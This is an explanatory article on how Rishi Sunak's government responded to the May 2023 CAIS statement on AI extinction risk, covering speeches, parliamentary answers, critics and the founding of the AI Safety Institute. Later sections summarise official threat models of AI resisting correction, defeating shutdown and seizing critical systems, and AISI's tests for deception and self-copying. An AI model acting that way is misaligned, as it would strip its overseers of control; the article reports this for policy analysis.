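# The Sunak government's response to the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

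## The statement, and what Downing Street had said before it

In response to a public warning that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister from 2022 to 2024, wrote that the government was "looking very carefully" at it. STV News used the phrase in its headline, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Several hundred scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies that build the most capable AI models. Sunak quoted the sentence in a speech that October, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

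No 10 (the prime minister, his advisers and his press office, at 10 Downing Street) put its name to a text about "existential threats" from AI six days before CAIS published its one-sentence statement, and No 10's spokesman had taken a question on the subject in April. Any estimate of how far the scientists' warning changed the government's mind has to account for what No 10 was already willing to say.

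### The text and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a par with other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The sentence contains no forecast, no date and no demand for a law, a pause or a regulator, so a government could endorse it without committing to any particular policy.

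The May 2023 statement concerns extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is somewhat wider, since it also covers equally irreversible catastrophes that leave some people alive. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. British officials usually said "existential", often when they meant extinction, and they seldom made clear which they meant.

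Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among the most cited computer scientists in the world, head the list of signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. So did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who had publicly criticised the British government two weeks earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also drew attention to AI professors at Chinese universities, to scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and to the absence of any leader from Meta. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on 30 May, and Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, reported more than 350 a day later.

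The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained in a preamble why the statement was so short. People were already discussing a broad range of AI risks, but "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and CAIS hoped that a succinct statement would overcome that obstacle. David Krueger, then a professor at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the single sentence, which more people could agree on than a long letter. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know it and know that the others knew it too. A researcher or a minister who privately worried about extinction could now see who else did, and could say so more easily.

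The statement was aimed partly at governments. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), said in its press release that governments around the world needed to confront the risk of future AI threatening human existence, and that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". Sunak had by then been using the word "guardrails" for twelve days. Hendrycks also told Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

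### From the white paper to the G7

British policy documents addressed extreme AI risk before Sunak took office. The *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for AI published in September 2021, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and a non-aligned system is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The strategy's list of actions also included work with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". These were short passages near the end of a long document about growth and adoption, but they committed the government to the view that the subject was serious.

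Sunak's government set out its approach on 29 March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Michelle Donelan's science department published it as a white paper, a formal policy proposal open to public comment. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their own sectors. There would be no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to introduce a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, but reserved the right not to if the voluntary arrangement worked. Donelan warned in the foreword that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" could stifle innovation.

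The white paper's examples of harm are mostly small in scale: a deepfake pornographic video, a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity, a credit-scoring tool with biased data, a phishing campaign. Existential risk comes up in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring AI risks. The team would also watch for unlikely but very damaging events, and the box gives two examples: AI biosecurity risks and "existential risks" from artificial general intelligence. (The online copy was updated in August 2023, but its correction slip covers only the consultation questions, so the box appears to date from March.) In the next paragraph, the government added that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. The white paper therefore shows that officials knew of the argument about extinction and treated it as a remote risk for a future team to monitor.

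On 18 April, Sir Jeremy Fleming, head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, briefed the Cabinet on AI. McGrath (2023), in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*, reported that No 10 gave little detail afterwards, beyond mentioning a "clear-eyed look" at issues such as disinformation. Sunak closed the discussion by telling colleagues that AI could be one of the most important policies of the next few years because of its significance for the economy and national security.

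A journalist then asked whether ministers had considered a potential existential threat to humanity. The prime minister's official spokesman, the civil servant who answers journalists on his behalf, replied, "We are well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence." He did not use the word "existential" or say whether the Cabinet had discussed such a threat. But he did not dismiss the question, and "artificial general intelligence" was the term used in the white paper's box. He added that Donelan's department was leading on the issue and that the policy remained "appropriate, flexible regulation".

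Russell thought this policy ignored what the government's own staff had found. On 13 May, Freeman (2023) reported in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* that Russell had told The Times in an interview that ministers favoured a light touch despite warnings from civil servants. He said the Foreign Office had consulted widely and concluded that loss of control was "a plausible and extremely high-significance outcome". The government had then produced a regulatory approach, which he paraphrased as "Nothing to see here". The government had asked Russell to work with it earlier that year, so he may have had some view of its thinking, but this is one man's account of an internal conclusion. His paraphrase is also a little unfair to the white paper, which did mention existential risk. His stronger point is that a monitoring team and a set of voluntary principles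 were a slight response if officials really judged loss of control plausible.

Five days later, in Japan for the G7 summit in Hiroshima, Sunak told the journalists travelling with him that AI could benefit the economy and public services, but that this had to happen "safely and securely, and with guardrails in place". LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), a Press Association report, described his comments as "a hardening in tone" and contrasted them with the title of the white paper. Sunak presented them as consistent with existing policy, saying that guardrails had "been our regulatory approach".

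His spokesman's language suggests that the reporter had a point. In April the spokesman had talked first about making the most of AI's opportunities and then about guarding against its risks. In May he said that "the starting point for us is safety and reassuring the public". He also said that no single country could solve the problem of AI alone, which anticipated the international emphasis of the following months. But the dangers in the LBC report are job losses and disinformation, and in the agency's account nobody from No 10 mentioned extinction while in Hiroshima.

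The science department's next formal answer to Parliament did not use the word "existential". A peer had asked what the government made of the concerns of Hinton, who had left Google at the start of May and was warning that some dangers of chatbots were "quite scary". Viscount Camrose replied for the government on 22 May, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the exchange. He said that he and the science secretary had met Hinton that month to discuss AI risks and opportunities. The rest of his answer restated the white paper's plan that existing regulators would stay in charge and central teams would scan for emerging risks.

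### The meeting of 24 May

It appeared two days later, in a joint statement with the prime minister's name on it. On the evening of Wednesday 24 May, Sunak and Chloe Smith, by then the science secretary, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The government published the two sides' statement as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).

Most of the text was in line with the white paper. Sunak called AI the defining technology of the age and said that its success depended on "having the right guardrails in place". He defended the white paper's "agile response" as the way to keep pace with the technology, and presented AI safety as an increasingly international task in which Britain was well placed to lead. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million to build British AI capability and advance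 safety work. The text ends with scientific breakthroughs and the benefits to society.

The new material is in a sentence halfway through, which says that the prime minister and the chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps that the companies were considering, and possible ways to collaborate internationally on safety and regulation. The text does not say how likely the existential threats were, what form they might take, or what specifically anyone had agreed to do about them.

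In public, the participants kept to lighter subjects. Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* quotes posts that Sunak and Hassabis wrote afterwards. Sunak wrote about AI's potential, "done safely and securely", to transform and grow the economy, and Hassabis wrote about scientific and medical breakthroughs. The press picked up the phrase "existential threats", which appeared that same evening in the headline of Blewett (2023), *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*.

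A fuller account of the meeting, published much later, complicates the chronology. In *Ground zero for AI safety*, a Time magazine article, Perrigo (2025) drew on two people with knowledge of it. They recalled a polite conversation about economic opportunities, after which Sunak surprised his guests by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By their account, he also got the guests to agree to let the government test their latest models before release, a promise that is absent from the joint statement.

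The declaration is almost certainly the CAIS statement, which was published six days after the meeting. Perhaps the sources merged the meeting with a later conversation, an easy mistake after twenty months. Sunak may also have had advance word of the text. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or in person, so the three men may well have signed by 24 May, and somebody could have told No 10. In that case the statement was already influencing Sunak before it was published, and the six-day gap is weaker evidence of his independence than it looks. The joint statement mentions no declaration, and I would not put much weight on a single recollection against the published dates.

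### How much of this was new

By most standards, No 10 had already acknowledged an existential risk from AI, though guardedly, five weeks before its acknowledgement on 24 May. When a journalist asked about an existential threat in April, the spokesman said that the government was "well aware" of the risks of AGI. The white paper had used the word "existential" outright in March, but it was a departmental document.

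The joint statement also leaves unclear who raised the subject of existential threats. On 25 May Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting under the online post *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023), correctly objected that the quotation marks in its title made it look as though Sunak had used the phrase. The statement records only that the group discussed the topic, so the chief executives could have raised it while the prime minister listened. Perrigo's sources do say that Sunak brought up the risks himself.

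Still, governments negotiate such texts with care, and No 10 could have stopped at disinformation and national security, as it more or less had in April. It chose to publish a longer list. This was a modest step, because No 10 had already conceded the point in April, under questioning and in other words. In May it volunteered the word "existential" in a statement that bore the prime minister's name. It had not yet said that the threat was real. Nor had it said that reducing the threat should be a priority, which CAIS called for on 30 May.

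### Explanations for the change of tone

The CAIS statement cannot explain a shift that the press had noticed by 18 May, unless word of it was circulating in Whitehall very early. Reporters at the time pointed to other developments. Blewett mentioned Sunak's "hardening" tone alongside the prominence of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, and Hinton's resignation and warnings. BT, the telecoms company, had also just announced up to 55,000 job cuts as it moved towards AI and automation. The G7 summit gave Sunak an audience and a reason to talk about international rules. In June, *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023) gave much the same explanation for those months, citing apocalyptic warnings from some scientists and public panic about ChatGPT, during which the government began to brief that it would toughen its approach.

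The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells took a more hostile view. While preparing a response to the white paper consultation, which ran until 21 June, he noticed growing reports of a "change of heart" by the prime minister, which he attributed to a "doomer" narrative that Altman and others were peddling. In his account, the companies influenced Sunak more than the scientists did. The meeting of 24 May gives this some support, since the men Sunak met ran the firms that any new rules would bind, but it does not show which side pressed the subject.

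All of these are inferences from timing. No official gave a reason for the change in any of the reports, and Sunak had denied in Japan that anything had changed. Opinions also differed on how far the change went. The student news site Punching Up (2023) judged on 27 May that the recent talks had already left the white paper out of date. But the white paper was still government policy, and Camrose had defended it in Parliament that same week. On 31 May, the day after the CAIS statement, Hayward still described the British government as "keenly light touch".

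## Sunak's reply, 30 May to mid-June 2023

Sunak discussed the CAIS statement with broadcasters on Tuesday 30 May, the day CAIS published it. He also shared it on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News quoted both the interview and the post but gave a date only for the interview.

### The wording of the reply

Sunak said AI "clearly can bring massive benefits to the economy and society" and that Britain could play a "leadership role" in regulating it by working with other countries and with companies. Of the warning, he said, "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk", one "like pandemics or nuclear wars", and he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this".

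Sunak attributed the claim of existential risk to "the reports" and the concern to "people", without saying whether the reports were right or exaggerated. He said he wanted to reassure people. Depending on their own view of the risk, listeners could conclude that he shared the fear of extinction or that he was merely being polite.

Sunak also changed the comparison slightly. CAIS had said that governments should give the risk of extinction the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak compared the risk itself to pandemics and nuclear war, but did not say that governments should give it the same priority. He would have had to say whether reducing the risk was a priority for his own government if he had repeated the original statement.

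Sunak cited talks rather than new policy to show that the government was acting. On 24 May he had met the heads of the AI companies, and they had discussed "what are the guardrails that we need to put in place" and what type of regulation would "keep us safe". He said he had also raised AI at the G7 and would raise it again with President Biden the following week.

Ministers had been much less welcoming of an earlier warning. In March the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had published an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in AI development. When an MP asked for the government's response, the technology minister, Paul Scully, replied on 17 April that people had raised questions about "the veracity of some of the signatures", in an answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. The CAIS statement was easier to welcome because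 it did not ask for a pause, CAIS had checked the signatures, and three of the signatories had been in Downing Street the week before.

The Herald's story on the statement quoted a Downing Street spokesperson as saying that "the starting point for us is safety". The Guardian had already printed that line on 26 May, four days before CAIS published the statement, so it was not part of Sunak's reply.

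### The same question at the White House

On 30 May, a reporter told Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, that experts now ranked AI's extinction risk with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked, "Does President Biden agree?" She did not say whether he did. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said its risks had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities. She mentioned a recent White House meeting with chief executives and said companies must make sure their products are safe before release. She described the statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the March letter, which Musk had signed, and said she would let the public read it.

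John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, gave a better answer the next day, 31 May. When a reporter asked whether the council took the warning of human extinction seriously, Kirby said that the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, and he too mentioned the meeting with chief executives. He finished by saying, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

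Neither government said whether the risk was real, and each cited a meeting with the companies as evidence of its concern. Kirby's "extremely seriously" is, if anything, stronger than Sunak's "very carefully". The British reply stands out because it came from a head of government who chose to circulate the statement and used the word "existential" himself, whereas the American replies came from spokespeople responding to reporters.

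### "Not zero"

On Monday 5 June, Matt Clifford went further in an interview with TalkTV. Clifford chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and was advising Sunak on setting up the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, he thought the signatories were talking about what happens "once we effectively create a new species", meaning an intelligence greater than that of humans. Asked for the percentage chance that AI could wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero."

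The headlines came from a different part of the interview, where Clifford distinguished this long-term risk from nearer ones, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He said such threats could kill "many humans – not all humans" within two years, so his timescale applied to catastrophic risk in the sense used here. He placed the idea that computers might surpass human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

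Clifford's "not zero" commits him to little, since it covers one chance in a million as well as one in three. But he also said that people do not yet know how to control these models, and he called for global regulation. Sunak had said nothing so direct. The Irish Times' report, which came from the Press Association, includes no comment from No 10, either supporting Clifford or distancing the prime minister from him.

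### Washington and the summit

Sunak flew to Washington on Tuesday 6 June. Jean-Pierre had announced the visit a week earlier, in the same briefing at which she took the extinction question, and had listed Ukraine, energy and climate, economic ties and Northern Ireland as subjects for the two leaders. She did not include AI. eNCA, a South African broadcaster, still expected the war in Ukraine to dominate the talks. The British side presented AI as a main purpose of the trip. LBC News' *My time on the plane to the US with Rishi Sunak* (2023) described him preparing to discuss economic security and "the AI revolution".

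On 7 June the government announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. City AM's *Sunak in DC* reported the plan alongside the CAIS statement. Scully later told MPs that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together, as Parallel Parliament records. Frontier systems, or frontier AI, are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The summit was the first substantial new commitment after the statement, but the announcement came only eight days later, so No 10 may well have been considering a summit already.

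Sunak told Sky News in Washington that he was not going to "get into the business of scaremongering", but added that "the creators themselves" had spoken of risks comparable to nuclear war and pandemics. He said that people who heard this would "rightly be worried", and that he had brought the companies together to agree guardrails that would "prevent those kinds of things from happening". LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) concluded that he had "appeared to acknowledge" the comparison.

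The hedge was fair, but Sunak's position had shifted. He now cited the people who build the technology rather than "the reports" he had cited on 30 May, and he thought the public was right to worry. Later in the broadcast interview he said that AI "also poses risks, not just existential, but also risks as misuse". Taken literally, this means he asserted in his own voice that AI poses an existential risk. The sentence was loosely worded and its point was that other risks matter too, so it is weak evidence of his view, but it goes further than anything in his reply of 30 May.

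### "Some would call existential"

Sunak was more careful five days later, on 12 June, when he opened London Tech Week, an industry conference, and appeared there with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hughes (2023) reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* that, when asked directly whether he believed there was an existential risk, Sunak began with the effect on jobs and misuse by "bad actors". He said people have always used technology to do bad things.

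He then turned to "capability overhang", by which he meant that a system may be able to do things its creators did not envisage. He said this led to "a space where people are talking about very significant risks", which some would call existential and others would rank "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war". He called this "obviously concerning" and said it was why guardrails were important.

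Sunak did not answer yes or no. He attributed the claim to other people with the phrases "people are talking", "some would call" and "others would say", as he had with "the reports" on 30 May. But he also explained, for the first time, how unexpected capabilities might lead to very large risks, which suggests he did not regard the whole subject as science fiction. He said without qualification that the prospect was concerning.

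Hassabis justified acting without certainty more plainly. He said that when there is great uncertainty and the impact could be huge "either way", the right course is to follow the precautionary principle, proceeding with exceptional care and studying the systems as they become more powerful. Sunak's position over these two weeks was similar. He treated the warning as a sufficient reason to act and avoided saying how likely he thought extinction was.

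### Ministers in Parliament

Ministers' written answers hardly changed at first. On 2 June, three days after the statement, an MP asked the science department how it assessed the potential risks of emerging AI. Scully replied on 14 June that the white paper proposed "a proportionate, collaborative approach to AI regulation". His full answer, available on Parallel Parliament, mentions neither the statement nor extinction. Viscount Camrose had used the same phrase on 22 May in his reply about Geoffrey Hinton's concerns, also on Parallel Parliament, so officials were evidently still using a stock paragraph. By 26 June they had a new one, in which Scully wrote that AI foundation models "could also pose significant national security and safety risks" and that the right guardrails were needed, according to Parallel Parliament. This wording was closer to Sunak's but did not include the word "existential".

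Camrose spoke more freely in debate. In the Lords on 26 June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that the prime minister had described unregulated AI as an existential threat to humanity. He asked how Camrose could reconcile this with a "tentative and voluntary" white paper, and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose rejected the word "tentative" but did not object to this account of Sunak's views, although it was stronger than what Sunak had told Sky News or London Tech Week.

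Lord Reid, a former Labour home secretary, then said that AI would soon be more intelligent than humans but without empathy, and might become impossible to control. Camrose, the minister responsible for AI in the Lords, answered, "Opinions vary but the risk is there." He added that if the world did not take due account of the risks, "the scenario that the noble Lord paints will become reality" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Camrose had publicly accepted that losing control of AI was a real possibility, a firmer statement than any Sunak made in these weeks. He was a junior minister answering without a script, however, so it would be rash to treat his answer as a considered government position.

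On 4 July, the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, asked Sunak about the biggest dangers of AI. He listed large social changes, misuse and national security. Again citing uncertainty, he also said that the existential risk must be taken seriously because there was "a lack of understanding at this point" about what the models might do, as The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported.

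On 24 July, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, read the full CAIS statement to the Lords and said the signatories were "shouting 'Fire!'" (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Camrose's reply did not mention the statement by name (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He acknowledged the "stark warnings" that AI pioneers had given about AGI and biosecurity, while allowing that these might be uncertain. He added that its central monitoring team would cover existential risks and that the government was accelerating work to set the team up. The white paper had described the same team and the same two risks in a box in March, so eight weeks after the statement, the department's formal answer to the danger of extinction was its existing plan on a faster timetable.

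### Distraction

Several British academics objected that talk of extinction distracted from more pressing problems. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, made the case most fully in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. She argued that AI systems are computer programs that "do what they are programmed to do" and that the story of a superintelligent machine is a film plot. She called talk of AI as the danger a "distraction technique" that draws attention away from the people and companies who build AI and makes them harder to hold to account. She thought this especially dangerous while governments were drawing up rules.

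Dan Hendrycks of CAIS answered the second point in remarks that STV News quoted. He said there was no reason why regulators could not also manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI, such as disinformation. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb.

In principle Hendrycks is right, since a government can regulate biased hiring software and study extreme risks at the same time. But ministers and officials have limited time, and Aitken was talking about how they would spend it. The British evidence from these weeks is mixed. Sunak put jobs and misuse first when asked about extinction, and the Online Safety Bill, which covered some harms from chatbots, was still moving through Parliament. His one large new commitment, however, was a summit on the most advanced systems.

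Sanchez-Graells complained on the media law blog Inforrm that British policy had "consistently sidelined" present risks such as algorithmic discrimination. If so, the neglect began before the CAIS statement, and talk of extinction did not cause it. He also wrote that the recent claims about extinction seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action, although Sunak had been promising guardrails since 18 May. He was wrong to assert that experts were united in putting the risk "close to zero", because Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed the statement within the previous week.

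The academics whom the Science Media Centre consulted also disagreed. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Nello Cristianini of Bath complained that the statement described no scenario that could lead to the deaths of eight billion people, and said that one was needed. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College said it was prudent to treat a superintelligent system as a threat unless someone could prove that it could not eliminate humans. Tony Cohn of Leeds thought human-level AI was not imminent, but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now". Cristianini's complaint bears most directly on the government. A state can prepare for a pandemic because it knows roughly how one spreads, but the CAIS statement did not describe how AI might cause extinction, so Sunak had no comparable basis for preparing.

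### The companies and the rules

Thomas took the risk seriously but was suspicious of some of the people warning about it. He said that technology executives rarely ask for more regulation of their own businesses, and that the public should be alert for "anti-competitive special pleading". Strict rules are cheaper for a large company to follow than for a small rival.

Sunak himself had given some basis for the suspicion by telling the public that he was discussing the type of regulation needed with the heads of the companies it would cover. On 26 June the Archbishop of York expressed concern in the Lords that the summit would be a gathering of business leaders, and asked whether civil society would be invited. Camrose promised "a broad church", but said that the government had not yet decided who would attend.

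Kayser-Bril (2026) later made the same argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He contrasted AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. He argued that AI executives instead talk up hypothetical harms, which makes documented ones look small and suggests that only the makers can manage the technology. He pointed out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it. His main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the CAIS warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and has since pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

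Kayser-Bril's account of how companies benefited is plausible, but his account of where the warning came from is weaker. He describes the May text as a letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out the non-profit that published it and the academics at the top of the list of signatories. He also says, citing American and European examples, that policymakers' documents dealt only with proven risks until a few years ago, but the British government had already promised work on catastrophic risks from AI in its 2021 strategy. He concedes that the executives probably never agreed on a plan, but saw that the message worked and kept using it.

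### Licences or principles

Hayward noted in the New Statesman on 31 May that the government remained wary of giving its rules legal force, and that existing regulators might lack the power to curb the dangers. The government's wariness might raise doubts about whether Sunak's concern was sincere. Hayward also saw a risk that Britain would be squeezed between the United States and the European Union, which was finishing its AI Act. That risk gave Sunak a reason to seek a leading role in AI safety whether or not he feared extinction.

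Labour, then in opposition, proposed tougher rules. Lucy Powell, its digital policy spokesperson, said in early June that developers should need a licence to build advanced AI models, similar to those for medicines and nuclear power. Developers would have needed the licence before building a model, whereas the white paper left regulators to deal with how models were used. The proposal would also have bound the companies whose executives had signed the statement, although, by Thomas's reasoning, licences might protect them from new competitors.

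Powell challenged the science secretary, Chloe Smith, in the Commons on 14 June, asking whether she agreed with the prime minister that her white paper was "now defunct". Smith replied that the approach was "pro-innovation" and the right one. Earlier in the session, she had pointed to "the distinction between regulation and legislation", saying that the government would use existing regulators and that a legal duty on them would come "in time" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2023). The following month, an MP cited Sunak's evidence to the Liaison Committee and asked what the department was doing to introduce reporting and licensing for large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. Scully replied on 20 July, again referring to a "proportionate regulatory framework" based on principles (Parallel Parliament).

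## The October 2023 speech and the Bletchley Park summit

British policy on AI had barely changed by the autumn, but Sunak was now willing to say much more about the danger. In a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before his summit opened at Bletchley Park, he quoted the CAIS statement word for word.

### The argument of the speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that it would be easy to give a speech about AI's opportunities, but that the responsible speech was about its dangers. The dangers he listed began with weapons, terrorism and crime and ended with "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. He then read out the statement, which he attributed to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts".

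Sunak then said that losing control of AI was unlikely and that experts disagreed about it, some believing that "it will never happen at all". But he argued that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did happen, and that since many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of such risks, leaders "have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

An argument like this needs some reason to think the chance is more than negligible, because almost any imaginary disaster would be terrible if it happened. Sunak gave no probability, and he did not explain how AI might escape control or why people would then die. Instead, he cited the CAIS statement, whose signatories knew the technology far better than he did and thought extinction likely enough to deserve priority. He used the word "extinction" only when citing the statement, and in his own words went only as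 far as loss of control.

Sunak added that people did not need "to be losing sleep" over the risk now and that he did not want to be alarmist. This is slightly at odds with a sentence that ranks the risk with nuclear war, though a government can prioritise a danger without asking the public to worry about it.

Sunak went further in the October speech than he had in May, when he left out the statement's call for "a global priority". He read out the call in full and said himself that there was a risk of losing control of AI. He still did not say in his own words that reducing the risk should rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

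In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), James Heale of The Spectator thought that "Dr Doom" suited parts of the performance. He also reported that some in No 10 believed Sunak could score political wins on technology because he was more fluent in it than other politicians. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, was more charitable in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023). He suspected that Sunak wanted a legacy, but thought he should "be taken at his word", since a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes.

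### The risk papers

The government published three papers on AI risk to accompany the speech. In the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), Michelle Donelan, once again science secretary, called this "a watershed moment". The papers differ a good deal in how much they support what Sunak said about extinction, and none was a statement of policy on it.

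The Government Office for Science addressed the risk of extinction most directly. Its paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if it was misaligned or if people misused it or failed to control it. The paper added that many experts considered this very unlikely and saw "few plausible routes" to it.

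They also set out the conditions. A model would first have to gain, or be given, some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to be able to manipulate those systems while defeating any countermeasures, including attempts to switch it off. The harm could be indirect, for example through a conflict that the AI's actions had set off.

The officials described three ways this might happen. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in a way that harms people, and resist correction. Intense competition might leave one company's model in control of many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Or people might become irreversibly dependent on systems they do not understand. Only the self-improving system resembles the superintelligence in Sunak's speech.

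Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath had complained in May that the CAIS statement described no scenario in which everybody dies. The Government Office for Science partly answered this complaint, but its scenarios are only a few lines long, and it counted "societal collapse" as existential along with extinction.

"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is also a weak finding, not much stronger than Matt Clifford's "not zero" in June. The headline of City AM's *No10* turned this into an admission by Downing Street that "we can't rule out" an existential threat. The Government Office for Science had marked its paper "Not a statement of government policy", and City AM included that caveat further down the article.

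Sunak gave the warning weight because developers were issuing it. The officials, however, noted that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment was "highly likely to influence" what industry figures said. They were discussing forecasts of AGI, not warnings of extinction, but their point still weakens Sunak's argument because the two often come from the same people. He would have had a stronger argument if he had relied on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the same statement and did not run AI companies.

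The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, uses the CAIS statement much as Sunak did. It says that many experts consider a permanent and catastrophic loss of control "a real possibility", and quotes the statement in a footnote as evidence. It also calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed", and says that no current system can replicate and adapt by itself. It describes the "overarching risk" as the public losing trust in AI and so missing its benefits.

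Sunak had also mentioned an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws on that material, but it covers only about the following 18 months. It predicts that AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones. Its list of the most significant risks includes cyber-attacks, disinformation and instructions for weapons, but not loss of control. The agencies' evidence therefore supported the first half of Sunak's list of dangers but had little bearing on extinction.

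### An institute and no new law

Sunak announced three measures against these risks: an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test new models; an international statement on the risks, to be agreed at the summit; and a global panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He said companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

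AISI opened on 2 November with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It took over the safety research of the Foundation Model Taskforce, by then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, while the taskforce's work on public-sector uses of AI stayed in the science department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for testing: misuse, harm to society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control, which was the extreme case in Sunak's speech. For loss of control, staff would test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

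The institute had little power, however. It was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

Sunak said he was holding back from legislation because of a general presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write laws "that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

Dragoș Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). "Nothing" is unfair to a government that was setting up a testing body with £100 million. But there is a tension in the speech, because Sunak argued that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction and a minute or two later gave it as his reason for not legislating.

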